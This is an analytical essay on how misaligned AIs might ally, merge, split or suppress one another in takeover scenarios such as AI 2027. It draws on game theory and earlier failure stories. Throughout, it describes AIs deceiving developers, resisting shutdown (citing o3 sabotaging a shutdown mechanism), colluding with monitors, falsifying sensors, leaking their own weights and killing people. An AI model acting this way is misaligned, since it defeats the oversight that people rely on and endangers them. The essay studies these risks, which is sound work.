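# Mergers and splits of misaligned AIs in AI takeover scenarios

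## What counts as one AI, a merger and a split

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an American AI and a Chinese AI are both secretly working against the people who built them by 2028. In 2029 the two AIs persuade their governments to replace them with a single new AI, which they design together. The governments believe the new AI will guarantee peace, but it carries out a private bargain between the two old ones, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

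In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's future and people lose it. People who study this risk often write scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how a takeover might succeed or fail. The AIs in these stories are usually misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from the ones their developers intended. The number of independent AIs often changes during a story, as rivals ally or combine, one AI disables another, or a single AI splits into parts that no longer work together. This matters for the humans in the story because an AI's rival might expose it or fight it.

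Whether two AIs have become one depends on what one AI is, and that is less obvious than it is for people.

### Weights, instances and collectives

A modern AI model is a very large neural network. Its weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. They are stored in a file, which an operator can load as many times as the available chips allow. Each running copy is an instance. Someone who opens two chat windows with the same product is talking to two instances of one model, and neither has access to the other conversation unless software passes it along. A collective is many instances of one model acting together towards shared goals.

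In *AI 2027* the fictional company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4. By weights, that is one AI. By running copies it is 300,000. Counting by goals gives one again, if the copies all want the same things, and Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that they more or less do. They defend speaking of "Agent-4" as a single agent on the ground that the collective has far fewer internal factions than any human organisation. Single copies do not mind shutdown, while the collective tries to preserve itself. (So do medium-sized parts of it, they add, which leaves some room for factions after all.)

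Counting by ability to act together also gives one AI, but only while the copies share a memory bank. In one of the story's two endings, the humans lock that memory, and the half a million copies then running have to message each other in English. Their weights and goals haven't changed, but by this measure there are now many AIs instead of one.

*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, a post for AI safety researchers, describes other ways to count AIs, such as by shared context (the text a model has in front of it), shared activations (the internal numbers it computes from that text), shared reward during training and shared role in training. Two AIs can easily share some of these and not others. A developer could have Claude and GPT, models from rival companies, take turns in one conversation and reward them as a single player, so that they have different weights but share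 a reward. Or a developer could have a model write some code and then check it for security flaws later in the same text. The checker then has access to any signal to cheat in the activations on the earlier text, as the writer does. If the developer instead puts a new instruction at the very start of the checker's text, the two steps no longer share those activations. The practical worry is that a monitor could collude with the AI it watches, because if developers adapted both from the same base model, they may have similar misaligned goals.

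For mergers and splits, it is probably most useful to count AIs by their goals and their ability to act on those goals jointly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reach a view close to this from a legal perspective. They imagine a Claude agent that launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies bring in a GPT-based service, a cluster of small Qwen models, Alexa and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the group used a defence contractor's network. The example raises the question of how many AI actors were involved.

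They argue that the law should identify agents by their shared goals, and they explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing one leaves both content, so the law has to treat them as one. We can apply the same test to takeover scenarios by asking whether one AI would accept its own deletion if the other went on to succeed.

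Two AIs with identical weights do not necessarily count as one AI. Arbel and colleagues point out that a goal can be indexical, meaning that it counts as achieved only if the agent itself achieves it. For example, a climber who wants to stand on Kilimanjaro does not achieve that goal when a friend climbs it. Two copies of an AI with goals like that could be rivals from the moment of copying.

There is a little evidence on how existing models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they were told that this was their only copy. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models therefore extend their self-interest to copies. They may be right, but the models were also told in the same prompt that they would never run again,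 which alone could make shutdown look worse. In any case, behaviour is a poor guide to whether two instances share a goal, since they can act alike while pursuing different goals or act differently while pursuing the same one.

Philosophers ask a related question about what in a language model, if anything, would count as a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend three candidates: a single running thread of one model, a stretch of such a thread in which the model keeps up one persona, and the same persona across many threads. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes work by other researchers with six candidates for an AI's "self", including the weights, the collective, the lineage and the character. Jan Kulveit's post *The Pando Problem*, named after a grove of about 47,000 aspen trees in Utah that is a single clone, explains why there are so many candidates. Much thinking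 about AI safety borrows its idea of an individual from humans, in whom body, mind and motives always go together. A reader of takeover scenarios can leave the question of minds open, because those scenarios depend on which things act as a unit.

### AIs that can talk to each other

Some people go further and argue that counting AIs is meaningless once the AIs can communicate. For any two AIs, A and B, that would together choose some strategy S, there is a possible single AI, with a slightly odd but workable design, that would also choose S. If A wants paperclips and B wants staples, the single AI would value some of each. On this view, the pair and the single AI would do the same things, so there is no useful fact about whether there are really two AIs or one.

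Two AIs with a firm bargain between them are, in practice, one opponent for the people facing them. It makes little difference to those people whether the bargain is carried out by one program or two.

But the argument assumes that A and B have already settled on S, and whether they can is usually in doubt. Talking is not enough to ensure agreement, since governments talk constantly and still arm against each other. The construction also applies if A and B fight until one is gone, because that is a joint outcome too, and some very strange single AI could have chosen it. Describing A and B as one AI therefore doesn't predict whether they will fight or cooperate. It also omits how they would respond to changed circumstances. If the link between them were cut, or A grew strong enough to win alone, two allies might stop cooperating, whereas the parts of a single AI would not.

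### The kinds of event

Writers use "merge" loosely, for things that differ a good deal in how they work and how easily they fail.

- An *alliance* is cooperation between AIs that stay separate and could still turn on each other. In *AI 2027* the American Agent-5 and the Chinese DeepCent-2 agree in 2028 to support each other's interests against the humans.
- A *merger* is an agreed change after which formerly separate AIs act as one and can no longer easily part. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from the group behind the earlier scenario, a Chinese AI and a stolen American one combine hundreds of thousands of their instances into one interdependent entity, so that neither can defect.
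- A *joint successor* is a new AI that two or more AIs with different goals design together, to carry out a compromise between them. Consensus-1, the new AI in the opening example, is one.
- *Suppression* is one AI removing or disabling a rival, so that the number of agents falls without agreement. An AI with a few months' lead might break into a competitor's data centre and wipe the competitor's weights.
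- *Ordinary succession* is one AI giving way to a successor, a new AI that it has built, wholly or partly, to take over its role. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 this way, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.
- A *split* is a change after which parts of one AI or collective no longer act as one. Locking Agent-4's memory bank is meant to cause one.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. An alliance becomes more like a merger as it gets harder for the parties to separate. Building a joint successor also turns two AIs into one, but the parents have to trust a design instead of a partner. It can also be unclear when a successor counts as a new AI. In the AI Futures Project scenario, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, and no particular day marks the arrival of a new AI. Copying alone does not split an AI. Later in the scenario, Agent-4 leaks its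 own weights across the internet and more than a dozen governments start to use it. Whether the copies count as one AI or a dozen depends on whether they still work toward the same goals.

Several companies also merge in these scenarios, but their AIs do not necessarily merge, and humans may choose to drop one company's AI. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the US president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders and much of their staff join OpenBrain, but the story does not describe their AIs merging with OpenBrain's. In the AI Futures Project scenario, NeuroMorph merges into its larger rival, Elaris Labs. NeuroMorph's shareholders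 get 40% of the new firm, and Elaris's model, Elara-3, becomes the only flagship. The same scenario confusingly compares the union of the Chinese and American AIs to a "corporate merger".

### What a scenario is evidence of

These examples come from stories about the future, each of which describes one possible path. A story's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given the steps before it, so every added detail makes the story less likely. If a story needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. With twenty such steps, the chance is about 1%.

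A merger could be likely even if each specific scenario that includes one is unlikely, because the chance of a merger is the sum over all the paths that lead to one. A scenario can also get every date and company wrong and still be right about the kind of event. Scenarios are useful as evidence mainly because writing one requires explaining how each step would work, which gives critics specific claims to dispute.

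Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time by asking what would happen next, and they scrapped it and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games for working through a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They consider the forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. They compare forecasting the later part, in which the AIs outthink the best humans, to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The alliance and the joint successor both fall in that later part. The dates are also uncertain. A November 2025 note on the scenario's website explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when the scenario came out, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

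Scenarios also differ in whether they are meant as forecasts, warnings or recommendations. A forecast is bad if something else was much more likely. A warning only has to be likely enough to worry about, while a recommendation has to contain steps that somebody should take. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer a forecast and deny that either ending is a recommendation. For the race ending, they followed what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely route by which humans stay in control. Because they chose this good outcome in advance, the deal between AIs in the slowdown ending should carry less weight as a prediction.

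The AI Futures Project scenario is closer to a controlled variation. In it, the leading company has two close American competitors and Agent-4 resists shutdown, and most of the rest follows from those two premises. In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo found the course of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises.

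### Four questions to put to each event

How plausible a deal between AIs is depends largely on whether each side gains, whether each can check the other, whether anything can enforce the deal, and whether there is time. For a split, the corresponding questions are whether the separated parts would gain by reuniting, whether they could verify one another, whether they could hold to a common plan, and whether they could do so before humans step in.

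Gain comes first because the AIs would have no reason to make a deal without it. Two AIs that expect a ruinous fight have a reason to bargain, as human rivals do in bargaining theory. An AI that expects to win with few losses has much less reason to bargain, so suppression seems more likely than merger.

It is hard to check an AI's goals. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American diplomats suspect that China's AI is misaligned and offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. The AI passes, but the Americans wonder whether it sabotaged the tests. An AI about to share power with another AI faces the same problem, although it may have better tools for examining its partner's internal workings.

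Even an honest partner may change its behaviour once conditions change. This is the commitment problem, in which it is hard to make a deal because each side would gain by breaking it later and cannot prove that it won't. In both scenarios, the answer is treaty-compliant chips, which are built to run only an AI that enforces the agreed treaty. Once most of the world's AI chips are of this kind, a side that breaks the deal has to fight the machines it depends on.

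But those chips have to be made first, and in the AI Futures Project scenario the AIs expect to need nearly a year to get enough of them. For the first few months, humans have to switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power to hold the treaty together, and two of the three AIs keep their takeover plans ready in case it collapses.

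## The idea that AIs would merge, 1966 to 2021

Rival computers joined forces in fiction decades before anyone worked out why they might. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, the Americans give a computer, Colossus, control of their nuclear weapons. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a direct link to it. The machines start by exchanging simple mathematics and soon move on to theories no human can follow. When the alarmed governments cut the link, each machine fires a nuclear missile at the other's country, and the governments restore the link. In the film, Colossus later announces that it has fused with Guardian.

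Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is a darker version. The great powers each build a giant computer to fight the Third World War. One of these becomes conscious, links itself to the others and kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. This is closer to suppression than to a merger, since the other machines don't agree to anything. Neither story has much to do with bargaining between machines with different goals.

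The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the question more systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes a chapter on what might happen if several superintelligent AIs existed at once. Bostrom wrote that such a world could later become a *singleton*, his word for a world with one decision-maker at the top, which could be a world government or an AI. One AI might make a second technological leap, large enough to give it a decisive advantage over the rest. AI organisations might keep growing because size makes them more efficient. Or the AIs might unify by treaty, which would spare them wars and arms races and let them settle space together.

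Bostrom's essay *What is a Singleton?* points out that some kinds of singleton would add layers of bureaucracy, which might outweigh the benefits of better coordination. Creating a singleton by force is also dangerous when the opponents are powerful. That danger makes a treaty look attractive, but leaves open how AIs with different goals could rely on each other to keep it.

### Wei Dai's argument

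Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had already suggested an answer in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a futurist mailing list. Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses a firm suffers because its managers and staff have their own interests.

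Two AIs have the same options, but Dai thought that merging might suit them much better. The argument assumes that each AI has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and that each AI picks whichever action has the highest expected number. The argument then goes like this:

1. The two AIs agree on a weighted average of their utility functions.
2. They build a third AI that tries to maximise this average.
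3. They check the third AI while they are building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.
4. They transfer everything they know and own to the third AI.
5. The third AI has no private interests that pull it away from the compromise, so nobody has to supervise it afterwards.

If this works, the AIs only have to do the checking once, and they then avoid both the ongoing burdens of trade and the agency problems of a human merger. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. The joint successor in *AI 2027* has the same basic design.

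Humans have nothing quite like this. Noble families joined their interests through marriage, and parents pass some of their values on to a child who later inherits. But parents mostly keep control of their property for as long as they can, whereas the AIs would hand theirs over as soon as the successor was ready.

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done it. This process might stop before it reached a singleton, because once only two groups remain, there is no third party left. Building a new AI avoids that problem, since the AIs that build it can both inspect it.

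In later discussions, people proposed practical steps for a merger. The AIs would bargain over the design, build the successor somewhere both could watch, move resources to it gradually, and then shut down. A sceptic with business experience replied that nearly every deal includes some cheating, always of a new kind. For example, if both AIs are supposed to shut down at the same moment, one could stay on. The answer was that the AIs could arrange the transfer so that any deviation helps the other side, and that they would be better than we are at designing such a procedure. They may well be better at it, but a gradual transfer only protects against cheating with resources that the other side knows about.

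In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) applied a similar idea to companies. Coordination costs grow faster than the number of employees, which limits how large a human company can get. AIs that coordinate more easily could run much larger organisations. Easier coordination would therefore tend to reduce the number of independent actors even if AIs with different goals never merged.

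By 2021 the idea had a name. *Values handshakes*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, uses the phrase for a proposed kind of trade between superintelligences. The entry quotes a story by Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, in which humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, a war would waste resources, might leave the winner too weak to face a third party, and might provoke the loser into doing something terrible. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can instead both become a new AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

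Alexander gives two reasons to prefer a merger to splitting the universe. A merged AI would present a united front to anyone who threatened it, and it could use every resource for whatever it suits best. Suppose one galaxy yields two paperclips or one thumbtack per unit of matter, and another galaxy of the same size yields the reverse. If each AI takes half of each galaxy, each makes an average of 1.5 of its items per unit. If a merged AI makes only paperclips in the first galaxy and only thumbtacks in the second, it makes 2 items per unit in both. Two separate AIs could do the same by trading, but they would have to negotiate and enforce the trades.

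### Could real AIs do this?

The most common objection is that AIs may not have utility functions to average. A neural network can behave as though it has goals without containing any formula for them. If the goals are spread through billions of weights, it is unclear what two AIs would combine.

Dai replied that the AIs would not need to write their goals down as formulas. They might find the parts of their networks that encode the goals, and optimise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. AIs that could separate their values from the rest of their networks could merge this way, and would outcompete any AI that couldn't. Dai also argued that self-improving AIs might move towards explicit goals anyway, because explicit goals are harder for others to manipulate and less likely to drift, and that even AIs without utility functions could negotiate and build successors with compromise values.

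The replies about competition and self-improvement seem plausible in the long run, but takeover scenarios often cover only a few years. The AIs in them are mostly the ones that companies happened to train, and natural selection among AI designs has little time to work. I think the last reply is the strongest, but it requires the parents to give a new AI the values they agreed on, a task their own developers failed at. The AIs may be much better at it than the developers were. If they are not, the checking in step 3 is the hard part of the argument.

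A simple goal such as "as many paperclips as possible" is easier to specify than whatever humans care about, so it is also easier to verify that a successor has that goal. If merging gives AIs power, this favours AIs whose values are simple and alien.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that AIs would be far better than humans at coordination. He argued that even parties with identical values can coordinate badly, since they may lack information or fail to settle on one plan. Dai replied that most real coordination problems do seem to come from differences in values. In a large company, for example, people shirk, expand their own departments and protect themselves from blame, and no contract can stop all of it. Dai also argued more generally that AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of those minds must be much better at coordinating than humans are,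 and that competition will favour them.

Others were not persuaded by the general argument, because cooperation doesn't always win in nature. An organism that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing can do better than those that cooperate. Dai answered that the relevant kind of cooperation includes a mechanism that makes it mutual, such as jointly building a successor. This is fair, but it means the general argument depends on the specific mechanism.

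AIs might also find coordination harder than humans do in some ways. An AI that can copy itself anywhere may find it easier to break an agreement and escape punishment than a human, who has only one body. AIs could also differ from each other more than humans do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. An AI could show another AI its code, but this helps only if it is really running that code. A superintelligent AI would be very good at both cheating and detecting cheating, and nobody in these discussions had a strong argument about which ability would grow faster.

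Hanson and Dai's disagreement matters for humans because of a proposal in Hanson's essay *Prefer Law To Values*. Hanson compares a future full of capable robots to a foreign country where you might retire. You wouldn't worry much about the locals' values as long as they respected your property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings even after their skills became worthless. But AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the ones that protect us.

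Dai drew a second implication, about safety methods. An AI built to always let humans shut it down or change it could not easily merge with an AI that lacks this property, because the merged AI would either accept human control or not. If merging brings a large advantage, the safer AI would miss out on it.

### Why rational AIs might still fight

Two AIs may fail to reach a deal even when both would gain from it, and the same is true of human states. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both prefer. *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. They have private information about their strength and resolve, along with a reason to misrepresent it, and they may face a commitment problem.

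Suppose that AI A and AI B each want as much as possible of a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, and the war destroys 30% of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to A and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to B. These add up to 0.70, so peace creates a surplus of 0.30. Any deal that gives A between 0.42 and 0.72, and B the rest, leaves both at least as well off as war.

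Many deals satisfy this condition, so the AIs still have to choose one. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If A's share is x, the product is (x − 0.42) × (1 − x − 0.28). It is largest at x = 0.57, halfway between A's limits. B then gets 0.43, and each side gains 0.15 compared with war.

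This differs slightly from the 60-40 mix in the values handshake, which divides the prize in proportion to the chances of victory. Under that rule A gains 0.18 and B gains 0.12. Both AIs would take either deal over a war, but A prefers one rule and B the other. The argument for merging doesn't determine which rule they should use.

Threats make the choice harder. Suppose B builds a weapon that would destroy half of A's winnings if A won the war. B's chance of victory has not changed, but fighting is now worth only 0.21 to A. Nash's rule then gives A 0.465 and B 0.535, so the weaker side gets the larger share because it can do more damage. An AI might refuse on principle to reward such threats, but the exact line between hard bargaining and extortion is difficult to draw. Some people who discussed AI mergers regarded this as the main unsolved problem and thought enforcement would be easy for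 AIs. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger obstacle, at least among humans.

Fearon's first reason applies when the AIs disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, each values war at 0.525. These values add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. The less a war would destroy, the smaller the disagreement that can prevent a deal. If war would destroy only 5% of the prize, no division satisfies both sides even if each thinks it has just a 53% chance of winning.

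Two superintelligent AIs could presumably compare evidence and agree on the odds more easily than two governments could. But one of them, A, may have a secret advantage that it would lose by revealing it, such as a flaw it has found in the security of the other, B. One suggestion was that B could commit to giving A a larger share if an agreed procedure confirmed the advantage. That might work if B can make a binding commitment and A trusts the procedure, but B would still learn something useful from hearing that the advantage exists.

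The commitment problem can block a deal even when the AIs agree about everything. Suppose that A and B settle on 0.57 and 0.43, and that B then dismantles its defences. If this raises A's chance of winning a war to 90%, fighting becomes worth 0.63 to A, more than the 0.57 it gets from the deal, so A will attack. B can foresee this, so it keeps its defences or fights at once, while its chance of winning is still 40%. A joint successor would solve this if A gave up its ability to attack at the same time as B did, but not if A could first weaken B and then abandon the merger.

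*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post that applies Fearon's account to states racing to build AI, puts more weight on commitment than on private information. It also covers a third explanation for war, that some prizes are hard to divide, which Fearon found less convincing. The two sides can usually get around this by trading concessions on other issues or drawing lots, but drawing lots also requires commitment. If A and B drew lots at 60-40, matching their odds in a war, and A fought whenever it lost the draw, B would get the prize only by winning both the draw and the war, a 16% chance.

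### Weights are not shares

If the AIs agree that A should get 57% and B 43%, building a successor whose utility function weights A's goal at 0.57 and B's at 0.43 would be disastrous for B, even though it may seem natural.

Say that A's utility is its share x and B's utility is the rest, 1 − x. The successor would maximise

0.57x + 0.43(1 − x) = 0.43 + 0.14x.

This total rises with x, so the successor gives everything to A. The same happens whenever the weight w on A's goal is above one half, because the total is (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x and the coefficient of x is then positive. If w is below one half, B gets everything. If w is exactly one half, every division scores the same, so the successor has no reason to choose 57-43 over any other.

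The problem comes from treating all parts of the prize as interchangeable. In the example with two galaxies, weights of 0.57 on paperclips and 0.43 on thumbtacks work well. A unit of the first galaxy is worth 2 × 0.57 = 1.14 as paperclips and 0.43 as thumbtacks, while a unit of the second is worth 0.57 as paperclips and 0.86 as thumbtacks, so the successor makes paperclips in the first galaxy and thumbtacks in the second. But small differences in productivity can be dangerous. If the weights are equal and paperclips are 1% easier to make everywhere, the successor makes only paperclips. The AIs might not know in advance which goal will be easier.

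The parents could avoid this in a few ways. They could fix the division, so that the successor must spend 57% of the resources on A's goal and 43% on B's. They could also give the successor diminishing returns to each goal, so that each extra paperclip counts for less than the last. For example, if it maximises 0.57 log(x) + 0.43 log(1 − x), it chooses x = 0.57. Or they could use a lottery that gives A's goal a 57% chance of getting everything. For AIs with the linear goals in this example, that is worth as much as a certain 57% share. Lotteries later came up as a way to settle conflicts between AIs.

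Which merger terms work depends on the parent AIs' goals. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described one AI that succeeds only if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that needs at least 60% to become staples. If they divided the universe 57-43, neither would succeed. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny, so an AI that knew beforehand that its goal was the less likely one would refuse to merge. Both would have a reason to agree to a merger in which a lottery chose the successor's goal.

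Dai saw a conflict between this lottery and standard decision theory because an agent that maximises expected utility can never value a coin toss between two outcomes more than the better outcome, since the value of the toss is an average of the two. So no ordinary utility function will make the successor prefer tossing the coin to choosing an outcome itself. The simplest fix is for the parents to toss the coin first and then build a successor that pursues only the winning goal. That successor is an ordinary agent, but the losing parent has to let it be built.

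### When the AIs have different beliefs

Averaging goals also goes wrong when the parents disagree about facts. Dai gave the example of two AIs that find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs a dollar. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and the best other use of a dollar is worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own combination and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying it, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so neither wants to merge.

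In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what a merged agent should do instead. They wrote mainly about people, companies or countries that share an AI, but the mathematics applies just as well to AIs that build a successor. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch had obtained the same result earlier that year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

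In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to an equal split, because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win.

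A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds the robot is indifferent between two options, but that still isn't enough. The colour has to change the weight the robot gives each person.

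Critch and Russell proved that this holds in general. At each step, a Pareto-optimal agent maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each party's original beliefs gave to what the agent has observed so far, given its actions. E₁ and E₂ are the utilities that each party would now expect from the agent's next action. In the cake example with equal starting weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, more than the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake.

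The effect compounds. Suppose two AIs start with equal weights, and the first gives each new observation a probability of 80% while the second gives it 40%. The ratio of their weights doubles with every observation, reaching 1,024 to 1 after ten. An AI with worse predictions could therefore agree to a merger that looked excellent to it and soon have almost no influence over the result.

If the parties share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights never change. This special case is an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, and the simple weighted average is based on it. The theorem is consistent with the problem with linear goals, because a 57-43 division maximises a weighted sum with equal weights, but so does every other division. Two AIs that could exchange all their evidence might agree on the facts and differ only in their goals, and then fixed weights would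 be enough. Otherwise each AI will want a successor that settles their bets, and Dai's two AIs with the safe would want one that judges each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it.

Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs when they build the agent, and that they have finished learning from their disagreement. The theorem doesn't cover what happens if one party tries to back out. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the parties stay willing to honour it after the bets have been settled, and they leave for later work the case where the parties keep some control over the agent. A parent AI that had lost most of its influence over the merged agent's decisions would have a strong reason to undo the merger, and it could try if it had kept a copy of itself.

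## Takeover stories before AI 2027, 2019 to early 2025

The best-known takeover stories of the following years made little use of the idea that AIs would merge. In four stories published between 2019 and 2022 by Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Gwern Branwen, AIs with different goals never merge. Humans lose control anyway, either because many separate AIs fail them at about the same time or because one AI outgrows everything else.

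### Many AIs that fail together

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) as an alternative to the usual picture of one malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. In the story, people use AI almost everywhere, including in companies, police forces and armies. The story begins and ends with many independent AIs.

In the first half, AIs are much better at goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and an AI can reduce reports by suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system gets too complicated for them to fix, and they gradually lose influence over where society is going.

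The second half adds AIs that want influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence has good reason to perform well because doing so gets it more responsibility. Many such AIs might work across the economy, behaving well because they would otherwise be replaced. At some point humans depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if much of it failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack knocks out a few systems, which disrupts others. The influence-seeking AIs now have more to gain from seizing power in the collapse than from continuing to behave. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure".

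These AIs all respond to the same change in circumstances, so none has to make a deal with another. They are like depositors in a bank run, who each withdraw their money because they expect the others to.

One objection is that the AIs with the most influence also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they should help prevent it. All the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. Someone replied that many military commanders seized power for themselves in China's warlord era without much of a joint plan. The critic thought that coordination would be hard if each AI had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. That seems right, because humans can shut down a company-sized AI that moves alone, so a great many would have to move together, whereas a few country-sized AIs might each survive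 the first response.

An AI that moves early gets a head start on the others, but a failed attempt alerts humans. Christiano expects some early failures, such as an automated company that runs off with its investors' money. But if people get good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before one they can't recover from.

The takeover might also be partial. In one suggested scenario, AIs have seized control of the United States and China, but humans still control Japan's AIs and robot army.

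Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a similar world in more detail. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training goal that matches what people want. Each AI in the story tries to produce results that humans will judge good in hindsight. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything still looks fine. People respond sensibly by penalising the AIs for any fraud that later comes to light, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors.

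This works until machines build and maintain the sensors, and nobody can tell without asking another AI whether a factory makes widgets or weapons. The AIs then disable or take over the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the data with data that always looks good, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

There are again many AIs throughout the story. A reader asked why they all seemed to be on the same team. Christiano answered that they weren't, and that McDonald's and Burger King would still have marketing AIs competing for customers. But he said many of the AIs would benefit from a world in which humans are deceived, so they would all tend to push towards it. He had no strong view on whether they would coordinate explicitly.

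The AIs can share this outcome because their goals are compatible. One AI can make its cameras show good news without taking anything from another that wants the same for its own cameras. By contrast, an AI that wants paperclips would compete for metal with one that wants staples. Christiano considered his assumption about the AIs' goals one of the least realistic parts of the story. If training instead produced AIs with arbitrary hidden goals, he expected them to conspire against humans much earlier.

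No AI reports the others, which is also puzzling because an inspector AI could earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano's explanation is that humans could not understand the evidence. In the story, some auditing AIs always report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would follow. People have heard so many false alarms that they ignore the true ones.

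Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is harder and the outcome is worse, but society is more competent. He placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The main events take about three years, which he thought was a bit fast. With more time, people and their AI assistants would have a better chance of solving the problem.

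### The production web

Andrew Critch, whose theorem about merged agents appeared in 2017, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) a week before Christiano's second story. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors exist at once. Critch wanted to show how humanity could die out without any one AI or person causing it.

In the main story, managers adopt software to help run their companies and find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in mining, construction, manufacturing and similar industries, trade increasingly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They switch to digital currencies because human banks are too slow, which also leaves regulators with little to audit. They sell people excellent goods at very low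 prices, so it is hard to argue in court that they have done any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

The web contains many AIs from start to finish. They trade, but they don't need to merge, plan a takeover or even dislike humans. In Critch's retellings, engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He calls such a process robust because it tends to continue if someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter which participant takes which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person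 catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member.

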